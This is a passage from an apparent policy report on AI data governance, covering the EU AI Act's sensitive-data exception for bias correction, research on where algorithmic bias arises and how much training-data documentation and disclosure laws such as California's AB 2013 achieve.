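Article 10(5) of the original AI Act created an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's 2026 amending regulation replaced that paragraph with a broader exception in a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may use special categories of data as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct the biases that Article 10 covers, and only if they meet six conditions.

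They may use sensitive data to correct bias only if they cannot do so effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. They must limit reuse of the data and protect them with state-of-the-art measures, such as replacing names with codes. They must control and document who has access, and keep the data from other parties. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Their records must explain why they needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

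The deletion condition suits a one-time correction better than regular checks. A lender that corrects its labels this year may have to ask its customers for their ethnicity again to repeat the test next year.

Article 4a also extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and the same six conditions apply. According to the regulation's recitals, deployers can cause bias too, and systems outside the high-risk list can also do harm, such as tools that score applications for public permits and licences.

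This matters to a lender that buys its model from a software company. The lender has the customers, but the old exception didn't cover it because it is only a deployer. It can now test the model on those customers. But it must keep the sensitive data from other parties, so it can't simply send its customers' ethnicity to the software company for retraining. It could presumably report the result, for instance that the model refuses minority applicants twice as often as other applicants with similar incomes, and leave the company to find the cause.

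The exception is only a permission for everyone the extension added, because Article 4a states that it does not oblige them to look for bias. Article 10 does oblige providers of high-risk systems to do so, but not until December 2027 at the earliest. The exception applies earlier so that they can prepare. Neither the permission nor the duty gives providers the data they need. Van Bekkum lists ways to get the data, such as asking people, running donation campaigns or inferring ethnicity from proxies, but considers it unclear whether providers will succeed.

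In January 2026, while the amendment was still a proposal, the board of national data protection authorities (EDPB) and the supervisor of the EU's own institutions (EDPS) asked for tighter limits in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*. They supported a wider exception in principle, since undetected bias can harm more people than the check itself. But to prevent abuse, they wanted to limit its use outside high-risk systems to biases with sufficiently serious effects. They also objected that the Commission had weakened the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", and that its use of the word "may" left it unclear whether the new groups had a duty to check for bias.

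The lawmakers restored strict necessity, ruled out any new duty and added the example of permits and licences after the authorities had asked for examples. They didn't add a separate threshold of seriousness. A "negative impact on fundamental rights" can be large or small, so a lot depends on how strictly the authorities read the text. The EDPB and EDPS expect data protection authorities, rather than the bodies that enforce the rest of the AI Act, to take the lead in supervising this use of data.

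### What practitioners do now

Wang and colleagues surveyed 185 people in 24 EU countries who work on machine learning products, from data labellers to managers. They recruited respondents from November 2024 through professional contacts and online groups. They asked about everyday work and avoided asking whether anyone had broken the law. Almost 30% of respondents worked for organisations with more than 1,000 employees.

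Two thirds of the respondents said they fill in missing values, 54% said they match data to a project's goals and 50% said they verify that data are accurate. The most common problems were missing critical values (43%) and poor documentation (41%), followed by privacy (37%), incorrect values (33%) and bias (30%). Asked why they deal with data problems, 68% cited the model's performance. That motive gives them good reason to fix errors that lower a model's test score, but not the branch's mislabelled repayments, which test labels from the same branch would not reveal.

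The answers also suggest that teams think about fairness late. For dataset design and collection, respondents reported attention to relevance 86 times and to fairness 23 times. Fairness came up somewhat more often for processing and evaluation, but by then the branch's clerks would already have entered their labels.

Teams that worked on fair representation were more likely to report problems with biased data (a correlation of about 0.58). Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that the work is useless, since teams probably take it up where the problem is already visible. They also found that practitioners who worked with legal teams were familiar with 3.8 aspects of personal data rules on average, compared with 1.9 for the others. The difference may not be due to the lawyers, because large companies and heavily regulated industries are more likely to have them and may train their engineers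 better anyway.

Interviews give a better idea of why the work is difficult. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) reports on interviews with 14 practitioners in the EU, ten in data roles and four in compliance at audit firms. The interviews took place between April and December 2025 and covered both real cases and invented ones, such as a model that performs badly for one group. The sample is small and leans towards large companies, and people who agree to discuss compliance may take it more seriously than most.

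Data typically passed through several teams, and the people who collected them often didn't know what mattered for the model. One data scientist at a bank joked that tracing a dataset from source to model would mean chasing five teams and seven tools. This makes systematic errors much harder to find, since someone who sees odd default rates in the finished data has to trace them back to the branch that recorded them. None of the organisations had a unified set of tools for the bias checks in Article 10, and they relied on improvised scripts instead.

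When practitioners found that a model worked badly for a group, they often needed new data, and managers wanted to keep using the model in the meantime. One engineer called this "a negotiation rather than a quality decision". Several said they had no clear criterion for when a fairness problem was fixed. Responsibility was also unclear. In one organisation, the data team thought the lawyers were reviewing its procedures, while the lawyers thought the data team had the procedures under control.

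The interviews also suggest that Article 4a's deletion condition is hard to meet. Participants repeatedly said that they could not reliably delete a person's data everywhere, because traces remained in derived variables, old extracts and trained models. A lender that wants to meet the condition should keep ethnicity in a separate file for testing and never let it into the main pipeline.

An assessor may not notice any of these problems. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, translate the Act's requirements into checks an assessor could carry out. They distinguish controls, which examine an organisation's procedures, from tests, which examine how something performs. Under privacy and data governance they list nine checks. Eight are controls, such as whether the company logs changes to its data, and the only test is whether it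 encrypts the data. They place bias under a separate heading, with tests for gaps in representation and for unequal results across protected groups. The list isn't meant to be exhaustive, but none of these checks compares a sample of labels with the ground truth, so the lender could pass them all and still have its 180 false defaults.

### Letting regulators limit the mix of data

Article 10 sets standards for providers' data but does not specify how much of each kind to use. *Smart Data Portfolios* (Yalta and Yalta, 2026) proposes that regulators set limits on the mix of data, much as financial regulators limit the risks a bank may take but let it choose its investments.

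A company would sort its data into categories, such as payment history or location records, and give each a weight, its share of the training data. For each mix of weights, *w*, it would train a model and measure two things. The first is the model's performance, which they call informational return. The second is governance-adjusted risk:

risk(*w*) = α × F + β × P + γ × R

F measures how unevenly the model performs across groups. P covers defects in the data, including unknown origins, privacy problems and unreliable labels. R measures how much performance changes when conditions shift, for example over time. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the regulator chooses α, β and γ to reflect its priorities.

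The regulator could then exclude a category of data, set a minimum or maximum weight for one, and cap the total risk. The company would choose the best-performing mix within these limits. It would report the mix to the regulator, and could tell a rejected applicant which kinds of data the model had learned from.

Yalta and Yalta illustrate this with a phone company that sells handsets on credit. They use invented figures and have not tested the method on real data.

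| Category | Share of training data | F + P + R |
|---|---|---|
| Payment and billing history | 40% | 0.06 |
| Tariff choices | 25% | 0.04 |
| Device attributes | 15% | 0.05 |
| Broad usage patterns | 15% | 0.12 |
| Detailed behaviour | 5% | 0.21 |

The example gives F, P and R equal weights of one third, reports a total risk of about 0.081 and compares it with a cap of 0.10. But the formula gives a total of about 0.023, which is a third of 0.07, the average of the last column weighted by the shares. Even a model trained entirely on detailed behaviour, the riskiest category, would score only 0.07 and pass, so the cap rules out no mix of data in this example. Only a separate 10% ceiling on behavioural data restricts the company, and its chosen mix contains 5%.

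A regulator could fix this by choosing a lower cap, but it would still have to decide what combined total of unfairness and poor documentation is acceptable. A single total also lets a company offset unequal treatment of groups with better paperwork, unless the regulator limits F separately, as the credit example does. Companies would have to train and test many versions of a model to find the best permitted mix, which is affordable for a small credit model but not for a very large one.

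The proposal is most useful where whole categories of data, such as location records and phone bills, differ in risk. It is much weaker against errors within a category. The branch's false defaults are part of the lender's payment history, the kind of data that the example rates as low-risk and uses most. F would not reveal them if the company measured performance against the same false labels, and P would reveal them only if somebody had already checked the labels against what borrowers paid.

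## Which harms better data can and cannot prevent

Kretschmer and colleagues put inputs first. Whether they are right depends on how many harms begin in the data and whether anyone can remove them there. The best evidence comes from systems that classify, score or diagnose, because researchers can compare their outputs with what turned out to be true.

### Face analysis before and after a public audit

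In 2017 several companies sold software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three of these products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They first found that 79.6% of the people in one collection of faces used by researchers to test such software, and 86.2% in another, had lighter skin, so a product could fail on many darker faces and still score well.

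"Gender Shades" introduced a new test set made from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. About 46% had darker skin and about 45% were women. A dermatologist assigned the final skin-type labels.

The three products classified 88% to 94% of all faces correctly, but they misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Differences in photo quality could have explained this gap, since the European parliaments' portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose parliament had good portraits and members with a wide range of skin types, and found the same pattern. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

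The companies received the results in December 2017, and the public learned of them the following February. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the test again in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered:

| Company | Gap in 2017 | Gap in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
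| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 points |

The gap is the difference in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. All three companies from the first audit had released new versions of their software, with overall error rates 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points lower. The software was about as accurate for lighter-skinned men as before, so the companies had not closed the gap by making it worse for the group it served best.

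This is about the best case the data-first view has. IBM said at the time that AI systems are "only as effective as the data they're trained on", and Microsoft made a similar statement. But neither company disclosed exactly what it had changed, so other changes to training may have contributed. The repair also came after outsiders tested the products and published the results with the companies' names, not in response to a rule about data. Amazon and Kairos, which had not received that publicity, still had gaps in 2018 like those of the other three a year earlier, although nobody knows how large their own gaps had been in 2017.

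The repair may also have been narrow. *Saving Face* (Raji et al., 2020) tested several products on photographs of celebrities. For guessing gender, the gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.25 percentage points at Microsoft and 0.5 at Amazon, compared with 19.1 at Clarifai, a company outside the earlier audits. Microsoft and Amazon both had their smallest gaps on this task, the one on which they had been publicly audited. The paper suggests that audits may lead companies to fix only what auditors test. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST examined 189 algorithms, including software that checks whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces.

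Collecting more diverse data can also do harm. To address the weakness the audit exposed, IBM assembled a large and varied set of faces from photographs on Flickr. The people in the photographs had not agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

### Accurate records of the wrong thing

The customers of a gender classifier have already decided what it should predict, so that needs no debate. Deciding what to predict is harder for a hospital that wants to find its neediest patients, because no record contains a patient's need.

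*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that US hospitals used to select patients for a programme of extra care. The software gave each patient a risk score, and those in the top 3% were automatically considered for the programme. The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to be considered automatically. At the cutoff score, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

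The software was trained to predict the cost of a patient's care without using race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care. The harm came from using accurate cost data as a measure of need.

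An inspector who checked whether these records were complete, correct and representative would have found little wrong. More billing data would only have made the predictions of cost more precise. The researchers instead trained new models on the same patients with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. They then worked with the software's manufacturer on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%.

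Doctors could also influence who entered the programme, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors' decisions corrected only a small part of the bias, far less than changing the label did. The error showed up only in a comparison of thousands of patients, and doctors see them one at a time.

The case supports data governance in the broad sense of Article 10, which would have required the manufacturer to state its assumption that the cost of care measures the need for it. A reviewer would still have had to think of people who are ill but get little treatment, and no measure of data quality would have identified them.

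### A limit that no data removes

Suppose now that the lender has the right label and every record is correct. Its model can still raise false alarms about one group more often than another. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why, in a study of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The argument applies to any system that sorts people into two classes, and needs four quantities, here stated for a model that flags loan applicants as likely to default:

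- *p*, the base rate, is the share of a group that would really default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged applicants who would really default.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of defaulters whom the model fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of good payers whom the model wrongly flags.

The model correctly flags all defaulters except those it misses, so correct flags make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. Among flagged applicants, there are (1 − PPV) wrong flags for every PPV correct ones. Multiplying the correct flags by (1 − PPV) / PPV therefore gives the wrong flags. To turn these into a rate among good payers, who make up 1 − *p* of the group, one divides by 1 − *p*:

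FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a flag is right 70% of the time in both groups, and the model misses 30% of defaulters in both. The groups differ only in how many people default, 30% in group A and 10% in group B. With 1,000 applicants from each, the numbers are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 300 | 100 |
| Defaulters flagged | 210 | 70 |
| Good payers flagged | 90 | 30 |
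| All good payers | 700 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 12.9% | 3.3% |

A good payer in group A is almost four times as likely as one in group B to be refused by mistake, even though flags are equally reliable in both groups. If the lender wanted to lower group A's rate of mistaken refusals to 3.3% and keep flags 70% reliable, the model would have to miss about 82% of that group's defaulters.

With better data, the model would wrongly flag far fewer good payers. If more informative records made flags right 90% of the time, and the model still missed 30% of defaulters, the false positive rates would fall to 3.3% and 0.9%. The ratio between them would not change, because it depends only on the two groups' default rates. The gap would disappear only if the default rates were equal or the model never flagged a good payer. A model that still finds most defaulters can hardly avoid flagging some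 good payers, since some borrowers will lose their jobs a year after the loan for reasons that no record could reveal.

Before accepting such a gap as inevitable, a lender should check whether the default rates really differ. At the branch that recorded repayments as defaults, for instance, correct labels would remove the difference. The formula limits what data governance can achieve only where the difference is real.

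The lender could also use a different threshold for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which one group has a false positive rate of 26.7% and the other 9.3% at a common threshold of 0.50. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its rate to 26.9%, nearly equal to the first group's. This change wrongly flags almost three times as many of the second group's harmless cases and helps nobody in the first group. By the formula, the share of the second group's flags that are right also falls, from 68.5% to about 54%.

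Which rate should be equal depends on what the decision does to people. The same work suggests equal false negative rates for a medical screening test that leads only to a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention, where a mistake locks up someone who would not have offended. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) opposes equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One reason to doubt the measure is that the gap in the table above arises even though the lender's flags are equally reliable for both groups, but that may not reassure a good payer in group A.

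*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticises the Act for calling for fairness without giving any way to measure it. It proposes that companies publish several measures on a dashboard and that users choose the one that suits the application. This would make the choice visible, but someone would still have to decide which measure to use, and they could not work that out from the data, even if the dataset were perfect.

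### The input fallacy

US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age or marital status, among other things, and lenders usually try to comply by keeping these facts out of their models. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, argues that it is a mistake for regulators to judge a machine learning model by its inputs. Gillis constructed a hypothetical lender using real mortgage applications from the Boston area, with more than 40 facts about each. The lender trained a model on 2,000 applicants and predicted the default risk of 2,000 others.

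The model still rated minority applicants as riskier on average when race was excluded from its inputs. Gillis then also removed the ten variables that correlated most strongly with race. The gap between the typical white and the typical minority applicant shrank but did not disappear, and it shrank partly because the model had less information to tell any applicants apart. The remaining variables together could still act as proxies for race.

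Deleting a column such as age or marital status does little if a model can reconstruct it from the rest of the application. In another test, Gillis tried to predict personal characteristics this way. Given one applicant above the median age and one below it, the model would pick out the older one 84% of the time. The equivalent figure for marital status was 90%.

The size of the racial gap in this simulation is less reliable. The mortgage data did not record who defaulted, so Gillis simulated defaults using a model of which applications lenders had rejected, scaled to match public default statistics. Any prejudice in those rejections would have carried over into the simulated defaults. The predictions of age and marital status do not have this weakness, because the original data included both.

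Removing an input can even widen the gap between groups' predictions. In another of Gillis's simulations, ability is equally common in all groups and able people default less, but the lender sees only whether applicants went to college. Colleges discriminate against minorities, so fewer able minority applicants have attended. A model without race as an input treats not having gone to college as the same sign of risk for everyone, and so overestimates the minority's risk. Adding race lets the model give less weight to this sign for minority applicants, which brings the two groups' predictions closer together. It is uncertain whether US law would let a lender use race this way.

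Some scholars would go further and allow only inputs that a regulator has approved. Gillis objects that this restriction makes predictions less accurate and can exclude the people it is meant to protect. In 2010 about 11% of American adults had no credit record, and another 8.3% had records too thin or old to score. If lenders may use only traditional credit data, these people remain hard to assess, even if they reliably pay their rent.

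### Testing outcomes instead

Gillis would therefore have regulators test what a lender's model does. The lender chooses the inputs and trains the model, and the regulator then runs the model on its own set of hypothetical borrowers to see what prices they would be charged. The regulator can do this before any real customer applies, and can keep the set secret so that lenders don't tune their models to it.

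The regulator then has to decide which price differences amount to discrimination. It can compare people from different groups who are alike in the respects that ought to matter, such as income and debts. Gillis stresses that choosing these respects is a moral decision. The more predictors of default the regulator includes, the fewer price differences will look like discrimination, with hardly any left if it includes them all. Alternatively, the regulator can ask whether a new model widens or narrows gaps compared with a baseline, such as the lender's previous method.

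This kind of test would probably catch the branch that recorded false defaults. A model trained on that branch's labels would charge minority borrowers more than other borrowers with the same income and debts, and the regulator would see that without knowing who had really repaid. A test of error rates against those same labels would miss it.

*A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (Coots, Nyarko and colleagues, 2025) examines profits instead of prices, using about 80,000 personal loans from a large US online lending platform. The reasoning is that if loans to one group earn the lender more, the lender is probably charging that group more than its risk justifies. This avoids the argument over which borrowers are alike, but it works only after the lender has made the loans, and it leaves out applicants the lender refused.

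Supporters of regulating data can accept most of Gillis's findings. The simulations show that deleting inputs works poorly, but deletion is a small and rather crude part of data governance. Article 10 asks providers to do nearly the opposite, by looking for gaps, adding missing data and examining what each record stands for. Gillis grants that some inputs are "biased measurements" and that more data can reduce this bias. Traditional credit scores, for example, counted loan repayments to large financial institutions but not rent or utility bills, so they understated the reliability of people who had only ever paid rent and utilities. Plain errors in the data also matter. The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2012 that 21% of consumers in its sample had a confirmed error in at least one of their three credit reports.

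Outcome tests also depend on good data. The regulator's file has to resemble the people who will apply and record each person's group. A failed test shows that something is wrong but not what to repair. To find that out, somebody has to go back to the records, as the face analysis companies apparently did.

Other inputs, however, reflect what Gillis calls a "biased world". If employers pay women less than men for the same work, a woman may really have more trouble repaying a loan. Her payslip is accurate, so correcting the records will not help her. More detailed data may make matters worse, because a flexible model will use it to distinguish more finely between people, leading to a wider spread of prices. Gillis points out that changing only the training data doesn't solve this either, because the applicants the model then assesses still differ. Someone must still decide how much of a disadvantage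 lenders may pass on to the person who suffers it.

### Different models from the same data

Models trained on identical data can also cause different harms. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They used the same data and method each time and changed only the random numbers used to start training. The models did about equally well on the ordinary test, but their accuracy varied much more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

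The researchers call such a task underspecified, because many models fit the data equally well. In a similar experiment with photographs of skin conditions, the models' performance varied more for some skin types than it did overall. An inspector who examined only the dataset would have approved all of these models or none. To tell them apart, the inspector would need a stress test, which checks each model under conditions that may arise in use. Adding pictures from the missing camera to the training data might also narrow the differences, if developers know in advance which camera a clinic will buy.

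Hooker (2021) argues in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* that bias does not come from data alone. Companies often compress a model so that it runs faster or fits on a phone, by deleting many of its internal connections or storing its numbers less precisely. Compression hardly changes overall accuracy, but the errors it adds fall disproportionately on rare kinds of cases. Techniques that protect the privacy of people in the training data can have a similar effect, and so can the length of training, since models tend to learn common patterns before unusual ones.

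Overall figures can easily hide such losses. Suppose 5% of a lender's applicants are farmers, and compressing the model raises its error rate for them from 10% to 30% without changing their records or the error rate for anyone else. The overall error rate rises by just one percentage point, which a manager might accept for a faster system.

Hooker accepts that data cause bias but argues that developers should also choose models and training methods that do less damage to rare cases, because they rarely have a perfectly balanced dataset or even know every group that it ought to balance. To enforce this, a regulator would need test results for each group, taken from the version that customers use, because tests run before the model is compressed would make it look better than it is.

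### Harms that begin after training

A model that passes every such test can still go wrong later. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes software at the University of Michigan's hospital that warned staff when a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the Covid-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients, the software began to raise false alarms, and the hospital switched it off in April 2020. Training data collected before the disease existed could not have included Covid patients.

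Kretschmer and colleagues would count this drift as a data problem, but gathering new data takes time. The hospital needed to stop the alarms at once, which required people who noticed the problem and had the authority to act. Monitoring software can help them notice. Teodorescu and colleagues mention a toolkit from LinkedIn that tracks drift and fairness measures while a system runs.

Organisations can also use a good model for the wrong job. Suppose the lender's model predicts default on small loans for furniture, and a landlord buys its scores to choose tenants. Someone who would default on a sofa may still pay the rent to avoid losing their home, so the scores will be wrong for some tenants even if every record behind them is correct. Article 10 would not have prevented this, because it requires data to suit the provider's intended purpose, and the data were good enough for furniture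 loans.

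## Documenting and disclosing data and training

The landlord might not have bought the furniture lender's scores if they had come with a note that the model predicts default on small furniture loans. Laws increasingly require such notes, but the notes reduce harm only if the developer records its choices, someone competent reads the record, and that reader can act on it.

Documentation can fail at a lender in three ways. If branch clerks logged minority customers' repayments as defaults but never wrote down that rule, the developers can't document it. If the developers do document it, the manager who approves the model may not see why it matters. A rejected applicant who understands the rule can't change the model.

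Failures to record flaws, notice them and act on them compound. To use invented numbers, suppose developers record 60% of serious flaws, competent readers notice half of those, and they can act on half of the ones they notice. Documentation then leads to a remedy for 15% of serious flaws. If developers recorded every flaw, the figure would rise only to 25%. Most disclosure laws and most studies of transparency concern only whether flaws are recorded.

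### Datasheets and model cards

Researchers designed the two best-known forms for such records. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the first in *Datasheets for Datasets*. Makers of electronic components publish a datasheet listing each part's operating limits and recommended uses, and the paper recommends the same for datasets. The paper's questions cover why someone created the dataset, what it contains, how people collected, labelled and cleaned it, which uses to avoid and who will maintain it. Developers should read the questions before they collect any data. A lender that has to state who assigned its labels, and how, may phone the branch to find out before it trains a model.

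Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed the second form in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card describes a trained model in a page or two, including its intended uses, unsuitable uses, training and test data, and test results for each group of people. Gebru, who had co-written the audit of face analysis software, worked on both proposals. A card for one of the audited products would have listed its error rate for darker-skinned women next to its overall accuracy.

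Both forms are voluntary, and many developers skip them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an earlier study that found model cards for only 44.2% of the models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Popular datasets have more complete documentation. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that 86% of the site's 100 most downloaded datasets had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. Completed sections can still be wrong, and neither study compared the cards with the data.

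*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models. The average score for training and data was 48.4%. Only seven models had a full account of how their developers selected and prepared the data, and about half had no information on measures against unsuitable training data. All but one lacked a description of the kinds of AI system the model suits, which the landlord needed.

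### Technical documentation and logs under the AI Act

Article 11 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to write detailed technical documentation before they sell a system or put it into service, keep it up to date and store it for ten years. Annex IV lists the contents and uses the word "datasheets" for the part on training data, in which the provider explains where the data came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned them. Other parts cover design choices, signed and dated test reports, and the arrangements for human oversight. The requirement starts in December 2027 for credit scoring and hiring, as do the data quality duties in Article 10.

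Buscemi and colleagues describe two ways for providers to demonstrate compliance: internal control, or assessment by an independent organisation known as a notified body. The Act assigns credit scoring and hiring to internal control, so nobody outside the company has to read the technical documentation before such a system goes on sale. A lender that builds its own model also assesses it. A lender that buys a model receives instructions for use, which must cover the model's accuracy and known limitations, but is not entitled to the full technical documentation.

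Under Article 12, high-risk systems must also log events automatically while they run. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Six months is a short time in lending, because a borrower may not miss a third payment until the second year. By then the lender could have deleted the log of the decision, although banking rules may require it to keep records longer.

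### What a bare log leaves out

Keeping logs longer does not help if they lack the facts an investigator needs. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, considers a bare log that records only which action a system took, when it did so and whether it had permission. The report argues that such a log can't settle some yes-or-no questions that matter in law, and works through four of them:

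- Did protected data leave a controlled environment?
- Could a human have intervened?
- Did an information barrier hold?
- Was delegated authority valid at the moment someone used it?

Janssen argues that to answer any of these questions, a record must also classify events in the terms the law uses, for instance by marking a file as protected data, and it must capture the relation between events on which the answer depends, such as whether one message drew on another document.

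Suppose a bank has two AI agents. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a planned merger, and the other is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. The log records a permitted read and, later, a permitted message. The bank broke the law only if information from the documents reached the message, and the log has no record of whether it did.

The same gap affects records of human oversight. A lender's log might show that the model recommended a refusal at 14:02:11 and that a loan officer confirmed it three seconds later. An investigator couldn't tell from the log whether the officer had the authority to override the model, how long the officer could have waited before the refusal went out, or whether the officer had already read the file that morning. The quick confirmation therefore suggests rubber-stamping but doesn't prove it. The lender would also have to record the officer's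 permissions, the time available and the documents the officer opened.

Janssen's argument is close to true by definition, since no record can settle a question that depends on facts missing from that record. Janssen also claims only that the two elements are necessary, and a record that has both can still be incomplete or false. Investigators can also look beyond the logs by questioning the officer and checking the staff rota. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts would judge the same cases from a bare log, a log with information flows added, or a fully classified record, but has not reported any results.

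### Public summaries of training data

Technical documentation stays with the provider and the authorities. For general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, the AI Act also requires a public summary of the training content. Providers have had to publish one with each new model since 2 August 2025, and have until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market. They must use a template that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline".

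According to the European Commission, providers use the template to describe the types of content, with sizes in broad ranges, and to list all large public datasets they used. They name their web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) and give the period of collection. They also disclose whether they trained on their users' data, and list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Such a list will probably include a national newspaper but not a photographer's small website. The Commission chose the level of detail partly to protect trade secrets.

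The template had little effect at first. By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz had found only five published summaries, none from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models by then. The Commission's AI Office could not yet punish providers for failing to publish a summary. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

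California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics that developers' disclosures must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected them. The law exempts systems that serve only security or the operation of aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body. It contains no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general law on unfair competition.

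Developers have described their training data in broad terms. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into categories such as public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. An illustrator could not tell from these categories whether a model was trained on one of their drawings.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued California in December 2025 over its training data disclosure law. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI also argues that the law is too vague and violates the First Amendment, which protects companies against some kinds of compelled speech. California replies that it wants only factual information that helps consumers choose a product. It calls this "classic commercial speech"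 in a filing quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Courts review rules on commercial speech less strictly.

On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues, because the company had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026)). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. The disclosure duty remains in force. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a brief in which researchers told the court that undisclosed training data can conceal personal information, illegal material and test questions.

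The same court has already split one disclosure law. It let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The court could split the 12 topics in the same way. LawAI notes that the court's reasoning may also influence other AI transparency laws.

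Even if California wins, creators would still be without all the proof they need to enforce their rights. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) reviews disclosure rules and proposals and finds that none would give copyright holders everything they need. The European Parliament has called for an itemised list of every protected work used in training, which goes much further than the current template. But none of these rules or proposals would require a company to measure how much a particular work influenced a model's output.

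### How much the large developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford and other US universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on their flagship models of that year. The average was about 41 out of 100, and data was among the weakest areas. Companies averaged 31% on questions about how they acquire data and 15% on questions about the data's properties, such as size and mix of languages.

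| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |

The overall average had been 58 in 2024, but the two years are hard to compare because the researchers kept only nine questions unchanged, made several others stricter and added companies. Some companies did disclose less than before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but a year later it no longer did.

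A fixed set of questions gives a better comparison over time. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied 24 of the index's questions to the documentation of 41 downloadable language models or groups of models. They considered only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The average score was 8.9 out of 24. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases from the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. DeepSeek's first three entries each scored 6, and later ones scored 5, 4 and then 3.

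Almost every developer in this sample disclosed how much data it used, but only two of the 41 entries met the criterion for the mix of languages, and only three met the criterion for subject areas. Islam and Zaman counted earlier documentation only if the developer had stated that it still applied, so a company that kept its methods without saying so lost points even if it had withdrawn nothing.

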